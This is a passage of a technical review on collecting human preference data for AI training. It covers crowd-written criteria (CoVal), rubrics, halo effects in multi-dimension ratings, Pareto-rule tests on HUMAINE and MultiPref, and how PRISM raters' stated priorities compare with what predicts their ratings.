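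A developer can find disputed pairs without asking raters for their reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response, and these picked out sharply disputed pairs better than chance (0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, where guessing gives 0.5). Ordinary Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. But a developer who knows only that a pair is disputed can't tell whether to offer a shorter answer, ask the user what they meant or fix a mistake.

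### How CoVal collects criteria

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public for criteria one prompt at a time. They used data from an OpenAI project on how its models should behave. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the US, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The prompts are synthetic and mostly contentious, such as "would universal basic income help the us economy?"

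1. A participant ranks four responses, which language models wrote to represent different points of view.
2. The participant rates six criteria that OpenAI prepared for that prompt, from −10 to 10. A positive rating means that a response should do this, a negative one that it should avoid it, and the size shows how much the participant cares.
3. The participant may write further criteria and rate them. Nobody else sees these, so each has only one rating.
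4. Language models remove entries that are unusable ("+1"), contradictory ("be neutral and take a position on one side") or irrelevant. This leaves about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, a set called CoVal-full.
5. For a shorter set, CoVal-core, a language model rewrites every criterion as something a response should do and merges duplicates. It then keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, with people reviewing the results.

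Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a record of why people preferred a response. But in step 2, raters are asked what a good response should do, not what decided their ranking. The ratings are therefore closer to stated priorities for a single prompt than to tags giving the reason for a preference.

To score a response $y$ with CoVal-full, let $s_i(y)$ be 1 if it satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If $n_i$ participants gave the criterion an average rating of $\bar a_i$, the score is

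$$S(y)=\frac{\sum_i s_i(y)\,\bar a_i\,n_i^{1/4}}{\sum_{i:\,\bar a_i>0}\bar a_i\,n_i^{1/4}}$$

The denominator is the total for a response that does everything participants want and nothing they don't. The table shows the calculation for two responses to the question about basic income. The criteria are adapted from real ones, and the ratings are invented. Response X is balanced and cites trials. Response Y cites trials too, but argues for one side and includes some history.

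| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Value if satisfied | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites data from real trials or studies | 7 | 16 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Gives arguments for and against | 6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Takes a clear, one-sided stance | −4 | 16 | −4 × 2 = −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Explains how the idea arose | 10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **36 at most** | **26** | **16** |
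| **Score** | | | | **0.72** | **0.44** |

X wins comfortably. But because of the fourth root, the sixteen raters who wanted both sides count for only twice as much as the one who wanted some history.

CoVal-core is simpler because a response's score is the share of criteria it satisfies. The four criteria for this prompt are to cite evidence, give thorough pros and cons, avoid implying that poorer people are lazy, and discuss the effect on work. If neither response implies that poorer people are lazy or discusses the effect on work, X scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.50.

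### How well the criteria predict rankings

For a fairer test, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 raters rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The raters were 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. Each saw three responses to a prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite of it that worked in up to three of the criteria, and another rewrite with the same number of revisions, aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

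The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. This held for both sets of criteria and both groups of raters, so the criteria also helped predict the preferences of people who hadn't written them. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, putting 75% of pairs in the right order with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core. Predictions were more reliable when the gap in scores was larger.

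Individual choices on contentious subjects are hard to predict, so 60% is better than it sounds. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of raters prefer the same response. A score that identifies the crowd's favourite 75% of the time would then match individual choices in 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of cases. A score that always identified the favourite would match only 70%, and two raters picked at random would agree just 58% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues plot the actual agreement between raters on a chart but don't state the figure. Agreement was 73% for InstructGPT and 62% for Safe RLHF's overall preferences. CoVal's criteria may therefore predict one rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would.

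The appendix reports a weaker result for the original responses, where the same comparison with the crowd's ranking gave only 61% for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core, or about three and a half of the six pairs per prompt. Oddly, the criteria fit new responses better than the ones people saw when writing the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly, because the original responses had a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made prediction easier, since larger gaps predict choices better.

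The way the responses were made is a more likely explanation. The original four took rival positions, so participants' choices probably depended on their politics as much as on the quality of the answers. The new ones were three versions of a response the crowd already liked, one of them rewritten to satisfy the criteria. It is useful to know that people like a good response better once it includes what they asked for, but the 75% figure probably overstates how well the criteria would predict choices between unrelated responses.

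### Writing criteria before seeing the responses

CoVal's participants ranked the responses before writing their criteria, so they may have just described their favourite. Testing on new responses only partly addresses this concern, because all three versions came from the original favourite and shared many of its features.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by having annotators write criteria from the prompt alone. Two annotators worked independently on each prompt, and a senior reviewer combined their lists into two to ten yes-or-no questions. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The annotators wanted a response to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The criteria a language model wrote for the same prompt were about the arithmetic instead, so they favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%.

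The researchers then had seven language models judge 1,147 pairs of responses. Without criteria, the models agreed with the human preference in 39–57% of pairs. Criteria that the models wrote for themselves raised this to 47–60%, and the human criteria raised it to 73–85%. People can evidently say in advance much of what will make one response better than another.

The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. These annotators also had a reviewer who removed anything subjective, which helps with savings calculations but would defeat the purpose of CoVal. The results suggest that a developer can't easily save money by having a model write the criteria. The five automatic methods they tested recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and generating more lists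 didn't help. Newer models may do better.

### Criteria that conflict

People who want different things write conflicting criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, CoVal-full includes requests both to avoid religious commentary and to include relevant Islamic context. Keeping both is useful to anyone studying the disagreement, but a reward model must give each response a single score.

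Averaging cancels out the criteria that raters disagree about most. If half the raters give a criterion 8 and the other half give it −8, it averages 0 and has no effect on the score, even though everyone feels strongly about it. A criterion that everyone rates at 2 counts for more. The individual ratings are public, so a researcher can still find these splits, but a reward model trained on the scores could not learn them.

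CoVal-core goes further, because a language model decides which criteria mean the same thing and which conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the result often reflects the dominant views among their participants. In the Senegal example, the core criteria leave out the request for Islamic context. The criteria that remain can still conflict. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion is to use a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

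Developers can at least inspect these decisions. On that prompt, GPT-5-Thinking satisfied all four criteria and GPT-5-Chat satisfied two. One of the two it missed was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. A developer who thinks a chatbot shouldn't press this on families can delete the criterion and see that GPT-5-Thinking still leads, three out of three to two. A bare preference or a helpfulness score of 3 doesn't allow this kind of check.

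### Cost and qualities that are hard to name

CoVal's labels were expensive. The median participant took about 22 minutes per prompt, and OpenAI paid $60 for the opening survey and first five prompts, then $30 for each further prompt. With about 17 participants each, prompts cost roughly $200 to $500, compared with about £2 per conversation for PRISM. The money also paid for rankings and written explanations, so only part of it went to the criteria. But every prompt needs new criteria, while a fixed form can be reused.

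Experts may also judge better without a list of criteria. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. They compared two documents for some tasks, and for others scored each document against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. The comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and the scores did so 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for scoring one document. On individual criteria, documents of different intended quality tied about three-quarters of the time.

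This result weakens the case for concrete criteria, since the lists were specific and experts had written them. However, the better documents were usually longer. After repeating 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, their success rate without the length-associated advantage would be about 56%, hardly better than the criteria's. Some of the extra length may have been useful legal analysis, so removing its whole effect probably overcorrects.

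Some qualities may be impossible to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that learn preferences directly from texts with models given only scores on explicit criteria. Their data came from votes, prizes and editors' decisions rather than ratings of chatbots. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, law and journalism, but 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Language models had searched for the criteria, so these figures don't show how much an ordinary rater could put into words in a few minutes. Spangher and colleagues also found that preference models that put more emphasis on explicit criteria captured less of what those criteria left out. A developer who collects criteria for short stories or jokes therefore has good reason to keep the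 raters' overall choices too.

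## Do dimension labels say more than the overall choice?

A rater who prefers a response overall may also mark it as more correct, more helpful and better laid out. The rater may have noticed three separate advantages, or may simply have liked the response and favored it on every dimension. The separate labels add information to the overall preference only if raters at least sometimes judge the dimensions separately.

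### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on judgements of separate qualities. Psychologists have studied it since 1920, when Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men on separate traits, such as intelligence, physique and leadership, were more closely correlated than the traits themselves could plausibly be. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) describes two ways this can happen when people rate a text. One very good or very bad quality can pull the other ratings towards it, or a general liking for the text can raise them all.

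Similar ratings alone don't prove a halo effect. People who spell well often organise their writing well too, so honest ratings of the two will correlate. To test for a halo effect, a researcher can keep the texts the same and change how people rate them. Any extra similarity in the ratings must then come from the rating procedure.

Ito and Kashima did this with 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles. Workers on the Japanese crowdsourcing site Lancers rated the texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, each task covered a single criterion, and tasks for different criteria appeared on different days. In the other, workers rated all five criteria together. Each text received at least 74 ratings per criterion in each condition.

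For each worker and text, the researchers measured how much the ratings varied across criteria. Rating everything together lowered the average variance from 0.54 to 0.34 for reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for profiles, while the average rating hardly changed.

When workers rated everything together, their average ratings for different texts spread slightly further apart. The standard deviation of those averages rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for reviews and from 0.90 to 0.96 for profiles, as one would expect if a general impression were raising or lowering all five ratings at once. Workers also avoided the ends of the scale more, which by itself would make ratings more alike. If that were the only change, however, the averages would have moved closer together.

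The size of the effect is uncertain. A worker's mood may change from day to day, which would make the separate ratings look more independent than they are. But workers can form a general impression even when a task has only one question, so the separate ratings may contain some halo too.

### Scores that rise and fall together

No comparable experiment exists for HelpSteer2, whose raters always scored the five scales together. One of those scales, helpfulness, also serves as the overall rating, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report how strongly each of the other four correlates with it.

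| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. A straight-line prediction of helpfulness from correctness alone would typically be off by about 0.4 points on the 0-to-4 scale. It would predict helpfulness scores of 3.8 for the short answer about Venus and 2.0 for the long one, which contains an error about the Sun. Our rater, who gave them 2 and 3, would be very unusual in this dataset, although the published scores are averages over three raters and individual scores vary more.

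A halo effect could produce this pattern, but so could the guidelines, which take points off an incomplete answer for both correctness and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more now that nearly all responses are coherent. Averaging over three raters, which the original HelpSteer didn't do, also tends to raise correlations by reducing random errors. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

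The low correlations are also hard to interpret. Coherence scores are bunched near the top of the scale, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. The 0.06 correlation for verbosity doesn't prove that raters judged length separately from quality, because a response can be worse for being too short or too long, and a correlation only measures straight-line relationships.

Closely correlated labels can still be useful in training, as they were for SMORM, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on both scores and choices. However, the main assumption of their theory is that attribute scores rise with the overall score, and a halo effect would satisfy it as well as a real relationship would.

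HUMAINE's tie rates are harder to explain by a halo alone. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety but in 10% overall, so in at least 55% of comparisons they chose an overall winner while calling a tie on trust, ethics and safety. Tie rates for the other dimensions fell in between. They were 17–20% in every age group for communication style, and for core task performance they rose from 32% among people aged 18–34 to 39% among those aged 55 or over.

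Many participants declined to guess which model was safer. The models may have been about equally safe, as Petrova and colleagues suggest, or the conversations may have given people little to go on. Participants' labels also produced different rankings for different qualities. Grok 3 came second for core task performance but eighth for communication style, and Magistral Medium came second for interaction fluidity but twelfth for trust. If participants had only copied their overall verdict, those rankings would have been the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every dimension, which could be because it was better on all of them or because people's overall impression of it influenced their labels.

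HUMAINE's pilot study, however, suggests the opposite. When Petrova and colleagues modeled task effectiveness and reasoning as separate factors, the estimated correlation between them was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate can because the method tries to correct for measurement error. An estimate this high means that the method couldn't distinguish the two factors from the ratings. Participants answered all the items about each conversation at the same time, so the pilot can't show whether the two qualities really coincide or whether a general impression shaped both ratings.

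### The strict Pareto rule

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, offer a more direct test of how much the dimension labels and the overall preference overlap. They use the strict Pareto rule, which names a winner only if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Let $x_k$ be positive if a rater favours the first response on dimension $k$, negative if the rater favours the second, and zero for a tie. Then

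$$
\text{winner}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{first} & \text{if all } x_k\ge 0 \text{ and at least one } x_k>0\\ \text{second} & \text{if all } x_k\le 0 \text{ and at least one } x_k<0\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The table applies the rule to the answers about the hottest planet. A is the short, correct answer, B is the long one with the error about the Sun, and C is the long one that names Mercury.

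| Comparison | Better on correctness | Better on detail | Better on layout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B | None |
| A and B with the error corrected | Tie | B | B | B |
| B and C | B | Tie | B | B |
| A and C | A | C | Tie | None |

If a response wins under the rule, it also wins under any set of positive weights on the three dimensions. Otherwise, the responses either tie on all three dimensions or form a conflict pair, where the result depends on the weights.

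Pan and colleagues applied the rule to 30,425 HUMAINE comparisons, and the four dimension labels produced a winner in 78% of them. If participants had chosen at random between the two models and a tie on each dimension, the figure would have been 37%, because 30 of the 81 possible combinations of labels produce a winner. The labels are clearly correlated, but participants favoured the same model on all four dimensions in only 17% of comparisons.

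The rule's winner differed from the participant's overall winner in 196 of the 22,437 comparisons that had both, or 0.9%. This excludes 1,295 comparisons in which the rule produced a winner but the participant called the overall result a tie. Counting those as errors raises the rate to 6.3%.

The 0.9% figure is weak evidence that the overall verdict contains everything in the dimension labels, because the test is easy to pass. If someone's overall preference is a weighted sum of the four dimensions, with every weight above zero, the rule is always right. It can fail only if the participant makes a mistake or if something missing from the form outweighs everything on it. Even a missing quality may not make the rule fail, because the dimensions are broad. A participant who likes a model's headings can mark it as better for communication, and the rule will then predict the right winner, but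 the labels won't show that headings were the reason.

### Borrowing another rater's labels

In MultiPref, four people judged every pair overall and for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues tried to predict the overall preferences of 80 raters who had done many comparisons, once from each rater's own dimension labels and once from the average of the other three raters' labels.

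For example, suppose a rater misses the error about the Sun, marks B as more helpful, marks ties for truthfulness and harmlessness, and prefers B overall. The rater's own labels correctly predict B. The other three raters give A scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for truthfulness (average 0.5) and 0.5, 1 and −0.5 for helpfulness (average 0.33), where negative numbers favour B. All three mark a tie on harmlessness (average 0). From these averages, the rule wrongly predicts that the first rater prefers A.

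In 2,707 cases the rater had an overall preference and both sets of labels produced a winner. The winner according to the rater's own labels differed from their preference in 16 cases (0.6%), and the winner according to the other raters' averaged labels differed from it in 780 (28.8%). None of the 80 raters had a lower error rate with other raters' labels than with their own.

This gap has at least three possible explanations:

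- **Halo.** Raters form an overall impression and it colours their answers about helpfulness and truthfulness. Their labels then match their own impression but not anyone else's.
- **Adjustment for consistency.** Raters see the qualities as separate but change some answers so that the form doesn't look contradictory. They might also change the overall preference to fit the labels.
- **Real differences in perception.** Raters notice different things and choose accordingly. Kaufmann and colleagues note that two of the four raters for each pair have a graduate degree in the relevant field, so they may catch errors that the other two miss.

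All three predict a low error rate with a rater's own labels and a much higher one with other people's, so we can't tell from the gap between 0.6% and 28.8% which is right. The gap also looks less striking given how often raters' overall preferences differ anyway.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues helps estimate that rate. They replaced the average of three raters' labels with the labels of one other rater, and the error rate was 29.9% on 2,175 cases. Since raters' own labels almost always point to the response they prefer, using another rater's labels is nearly the same as using that rater's overall preference. Two raters in this sample must therefore prefer different responses about 30% of the time. Similarly, InstructGPT's labelers disagreed about 27% of the time. In MultiPref, which had four raters, Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of pairs as diverging, leaving out pairs on which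 everyone's preference was slight. If the raters split three to one or two to two on the diverging pairs, any two of them would disagree in 20–26% of cases overall.

The 28.8% figure probably doesn't exceed ordinary disagreement between raters. People differ about which response is more helpful or truthful roughly as often as they differ about which is better. This makes it hard to treat dimension labels as measurements of the responses, since each label also depends on who gave it. The labels may still be informative, because raters who really see different things in the responses would also disagree.

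If every rater made mistakes independently and at the same rate, taking the majority of three should lower the error rate from 29.9% to about 24%. On the same cases it fell only to 27.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the disagreement isn't just carelessness and that much of it is concentrated on pairs that divide people, as Zhang and colleagues also concluded from reading such pairs.

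Changing one quality of a response and leaving the rest alone would give better evidence. If adding headings raised the ratings for truthfulness, the cause could only be a halo effect or something like it. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which assertive wording biased people's feedback, so raters' labels for factual accuracy probably reflect more than accuracy.

### When the dimensions conflict

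A reason tag can add the most in conflict pairs, where each response is better on some dimension. There, knowing which dimension mattered can change the prediction, which it can't do when one response is at least as good on every dimension. The tag is still redundant if each response leads on only one dimension, because the choice already shows which dimension won. But if our rater picks B despite the error, we can't tell whether its detail or its layout was decisive without asking.

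Such pairs are uncommon. The table uses Pan and colleagues' counts to group HUMAINE's comparisons by how the four dimension labels split. Its last column covers only comparisons with an overall winner.

| Split between the two models | Comparisons | Share of all comparisons | Overall winner went against the side with more dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one dimension for one model, none for the other | 23,732 | 78.0% | 0.9% |
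| Three against one | 756 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tie | 2,222 | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Equal numbers on each side, or ties on everything | 3,715 | 12.2% | Not applicable |

Between 10% and 22% of the comparisons are conflict pairs, depending on how many in the last row are tied on every dimension. A developer who always picked the response that won on more dimensions would correctly predict 96% of the three-against-one choices and 87% of the two-against-one choices, without asking raters for a reason. Tags would have to improve on those rates to be worth collecting.

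However, the dimensions don't all count equally. When one response won on trust, ethics and safety but lost on the other three dimensions, it won overall in 14 of 225 cases (6%). When a response won only on one of the other dimensions, it won overall in 14 of 498 cases (3%). These numbers are small, but they suggest that some participants cared enough about trust to let it override the other three dimensions.

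Conflict is even rarer in MultiPref. Of the cases where a rater preferred one response overall, only 7% had no winner based on that rater's own dimension labels, and some of those were ties on every dimension. One reason may be that almost any advantage can count as helpfulness.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a rater's past choices in conflict pairs could predict later ones. They began with every set of weights that added up to 1 and gave each dimension at least 0.01. Each choice then ruled out the sets that would have favoured the other response. Suppose B is 1 point more helpful but 0.5 points less truthful, and the rater picks B. The weight on helpfulness must then be more than half the weight on truthfulness. If the rater later picks a response that is 0.5 points more helpful and 0.5 points less truthful, the weight on helpfulness must be the larger of the two. The method predicts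 a new choice only when every remaining set of weights favours the same response.

With up to four past conflict pairs per rater, the method predicted a choice in 110 comparisons that the strict Pareto rule had left open. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of them, and the prediction was wrong in 16 (15.1%). The strict Pareto rule's error rate on these raters' labels was 0.7%. Using up to eight past pairs didn't help, with 16 errors in 95 predictions (16.8%), and no set of weights could explain the past choices of four of the 80 raters. Conflict pairs were also hard to find. The raters had made an average of 92 earlier comparisons each, but the search for up to eight conflict pairs per rater found only 225 of a possible 640.

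An 85% success rate is far better than guessing, but it is low for a method that makes predictions only when they should be certain. The most likely reason is that people don't apply fixed weights. Someone may forgive an error in a poem but reject a tax answer for a smaller one. If so, tags from past comparisons might not predict new choices much better. A tag would still help explain the comparison it came from, and a developer with enough tags could learn how the weights depend on the prompt.

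A small set of comparisons provides the best evidence that dimension labels and overall preferences are separate observations. Pan and colleagues found 23 conflict pairs in which all four raters agreed about which response was better on each of the three dimensions. In seven of these pairs, the raters still preferred different responses overall, and in four of those seven, their labels also matched in strength. Raters never disagreed overall in the 50 pairs with unanimous dimension labels and no conflict. The raters who disagreed saw the same trade-off but resolved it differently, which a developer couldn't learn from the dimension labels or a majority vote. Asking them what decided their choice might have shown this. But seven comparisons are very few, and a developer would have to search a large dataset to find more.

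### Separating or correcting the ratings

The simplest way to avoid a halo effect is to have different people rate different dimensions, so that nobody has an earlier answer to be consistent with. This costs more because every rater has to read the response. Ito and Kashima paid 5 cents for a set of five ratings and 2 cents for a single one, so five separate ratings cost twice as much per text.

If one person judges correctness, another judges layout and a third picks the better response, the first two sets of labels also give little evidence of why the third person chose it. The MultiPref results show that other people's labels would point to the wrong response almost 30% of the time. Using separate raters suits a developer who wants a cleaner measure of correctness for training. A developer who wants to know a rater's reasons would do better to have the same rater answer the questions at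 different times, as some of Ito and Kashima's workers did by taking part on several days.

Ito and Kashima also propose a statistical correction for ratings that people have already given together. Their basic model treats the rating that worker $j$ gives text $i$ on criterion $m$ as a sum of the text's general quality $t_i$, its particular strength on that criterion $q_i^{(m)}$, the worker's leniency $b_j$ and the criterion's usual level $c^{(m)}$, plus noise. The correction replaces general quality and leniency with the worker's impression of that text, $\mu_{ij}$:

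$$
x_{ij}^{(m)} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_{ij}+q_i^{(m)}+c^{(m)},\; r_i^{(m)}+w_j^{(m)}\big), \qquad \mu_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(t_i+b_j,\,1)
$$

$r_i^{(m)}$ and $w_j^{(m)}$ describe how much ratings vary for that text and that worker. Suppose a worker who is not usually lenient gives a text of general quality 3 ratings near 4.5 on all five criteria. The basic model treats these as five separate signs that the text is good. The corrected model can attribute them to one unusually favourable impression, so it gives them less weight as evidence of the text's quality.

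To test the correction, Ito and Kashima took ratings that a few workers had given together and tried to recover the average of 100 ratings given separately. The table shows rank correlations with that average when they used ten workers.

| Criterion | Reviews, basic model | Reviews, with impression | Profiles, basic model | Profiles, with impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
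| Organisation | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Writing style | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Overall quality | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The correction helped with every criterion for reviews and with four of the five for profiles. It was less dependable with fewer workers, and with six it made the estimates for profiles worse on four criteria. A version that also assumed equal noise across criteria did better in some tests and worse in others. The method needs several ratings of each text, so it could be applied to HelpSteer2 or MultiPref but not to PRISM or HUMAINE, where one person judges each conversation. It also can't recover a distinction that raters never made, so if nobody checked the claim about the Sun, subtracting the raters' general impression won't reveal the error.

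### Whether AI raters do the same

Using language models instead of people doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four qualities in a single output. Its scores for coherence and for factual consistency with the article correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A language model generates each score with the earlier ones in its context, so earlier scores can influence later ones. When the researchers moved coherence from first to third, the agreement between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' fell from 0.40 to 0.36. Requesting each score separately avoids this influence but takes more requests.

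Those models date from 2023. Pan and colleagues tested newer ones on the 23 conflict pairs in which four people had seen the same trade-off, showing each pair in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol gave dimension labels that made one response a clear winner in 16 of 45 valid answers. Three smaller Qwen models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. In all these answers, the verdict followed from the model's own labels, but the labels did not include the trade-off that people had seen.

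This looks like a halo, though a model may judge helpfulness or truthfulness differently from the raters. The researchers had also picked pairs on which all four people agreed, and a fifth person might not have agreed with them either. Asking for an overall verdict in the same answer doesn't seem to be the cause. GPT-6.1-sol's agreement with human labels was 52.2% when Pan and colleagues asked only for the dimension labels and 51.7% when they also asked for a verdict (guessing would score 33%). For the largest Qwen model, the figures were 50.5% and 50.7%. Pan and colleagues requested all three labels together in both versions, so one label could have influenced the next.

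GPT-6.1-sol did much better in another test, where a program could check the criteria. The responses answered simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and the criteria included a correct answer, two required facts and a word limit. The model recognised the conflict in all 400 presentations of conflict pairs and labelled all five criteria correctly in 351. The questions were far easier than most of what people ask a chatbot, but the result favours concrete criteria. Raters can call a response "helpful" for almost any reason they prefer it, but liking it won't make it seem to meet a nine-word limit.

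## Do raters' stated reasons match what predicts their choices?

A rater can give an honest reason and still be wrong about what decided the choice. Our rater might say that B, the long answer about Venus, won because it was informative, even though any answer of that length would have won. To check, a researcher has to estimate from many choices which qualities predict the rater's choices, then compare those qualities with the reasons the rater gave.

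### Estimating what raters reward

Suppose a rater says that errors matter to them but length doesn't. Given two equally accurate responses, the rater scores the longer one 6 points higher. In a second pair, the longer response also contains an extra error, and its lead shrinks to 2 points. If the rater weighs things consistently, the extra length adds 6 points and the error subtracts 4, so both affect the rater's scores, even though the rater said length doesn't matter.

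Real ratings are noisy, and responses differ in many ways at once, so researchers collect many ratings and use regression to find the weights that fit them best. By the early 1970s, psychologists were already comparing such weights with the ones people report. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that they have generally found only a partial match.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, did the first half of this comparison on a large scale. They took 5,240 votes from Chatbot Arena, the site now called LMArena, and compared the two responses in each pair on 29 properties, such as "friendly", "admits limits" and "no severe errors". GPT-4-Turbo supplied nearly all the ratings. For each property $i$, they recorded whether the first response was ahead ($\phi_i = 1$), behind ($-1$) or level ($0$), and fitted

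$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

A response that is ahead only on property $i$ then wins with probability $\sigma(\alpha_i)$. Averaged over kinds of request, this probability was 63% for fewer severe errors, 52% for fewer moderate errors and 49% for fewer minor ones. When GPT-4-Turbo chose between the responses, the probability for fewer severe errors was 76%. People disliked responses that admitted their limits, and when their prompt took a stance, they favoured responses that supported it.

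If the false claim about the Sun counts as a severe error, avoiding it would raise the short answer's chances of being preferred only from 50% to 63%, other things being equal. The voters may still have cared about errors but failed to notice them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether their weights predict choices. They instructed four chatbots to show either the three properties that people liked most for that kind of request or the three they liked least, and two of the researchers judged the responses to 80 prompts. The popular properties raised a chatbot's win rate by at most 4 percentage points, and the unpopular ones lowered it by 2.5 to 20 points. The weights evidently capture something about people's preferences, but the voters gave no reasons that could be compared with the weights.

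### What PRISM's participants rewarded

PRISM has both ratings and reasons. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 participants had rated at the start of 7,978 conversations. They measured twelve concrete features of each response, meaning properties of the text itself. Seven were stand-ins for the seven qualities that participants had rated for importance, and the survey had never mentioned the other five. The researchers then fitted this regression:

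$$\text{rating of response } j = a + \sum_k \beta_k x_{jk} + b_{\text{chatbot}} + b_{\text{position}} + \text{noise}$$

The term $a$ has a separate value for each conversation. It accounts for everything the responses in that conversation share, including the prompt and the rater's leniency, so the regression compares only responses to the same prompt. Each $x_{jk}$ is a feature measured in standard deviations, and $\beta_k$ is its weight in rating points. The two $b$ terms adjust for which chatbot wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

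| Quality in the survey | Average stated importance, out of 100 | Text feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Absence of defects such as cut-off endings | 1.58 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Words of caution | 0.05 |
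| Summarises several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.65 |
| Creative | 69.8 | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflects the participant's values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.83 |
| Not in the survey | | Length | 5.56 |
| Not in the survey | | Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Not in the survey | | Positive tone | 0.19 |
| Not in the survey | | Praise for the user | 0.09 |
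| Not in the survey | | Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, even though PRISM's designers had tried to keep length from mattering and the median response in the sample had only 57 words. People may not have been rewarding length for its own sake, because longer responses may contain more useful information, which none of the other features measures well. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two responses from the same chatbot, the weight on length was 1.84.

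The twelve features explain only a small part of the ratings. The chatbot's identity and its response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding the features raised that to 25.6%. The features' weights also changed with the request. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial subjects than in those on any subject, and refusals lowered ratings by 1.18 points less. A participant who gave a single importance figure for each quality could not have described these changes, even with perfect self-knowledge.

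### Priorities stated in advance

The averages in the table can't show whether individuals know their own priorities. For that, the researchers tested whether people who said that a quality mattered more to them also gave more weight to the matching feature. They first turned each person's answers into relative priorities. Someone whose seven ratings average 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and who gives factuality 90 has a relative priority of 1 for factuality. The weight on feature $k$ for participant $i$ then becomes

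$$\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

where $S_{ik}$ is the relative priority. A positive $\gamma_k$ means that people act on what they say.

The average $\gamma$ over the seven qualities was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so the researchers found no clear relationship between raters' stated reasons and what predicted their choices. The most promising result was for helpfulness, where a relative priority of 1 raised the weight on similarity to the prompt by 0.69, from 3.69 to 4.38. After a correction for testing seven qualities, that increase was no longer significant, but the result of a similar test with absolute ratings of importance was.

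Many of the features are poor proxies for the qualities. For example, B's false claim that Venus is closest to the Sun raises B's score for "factual and informative" because "Venus" and "Sun" are capitalised.

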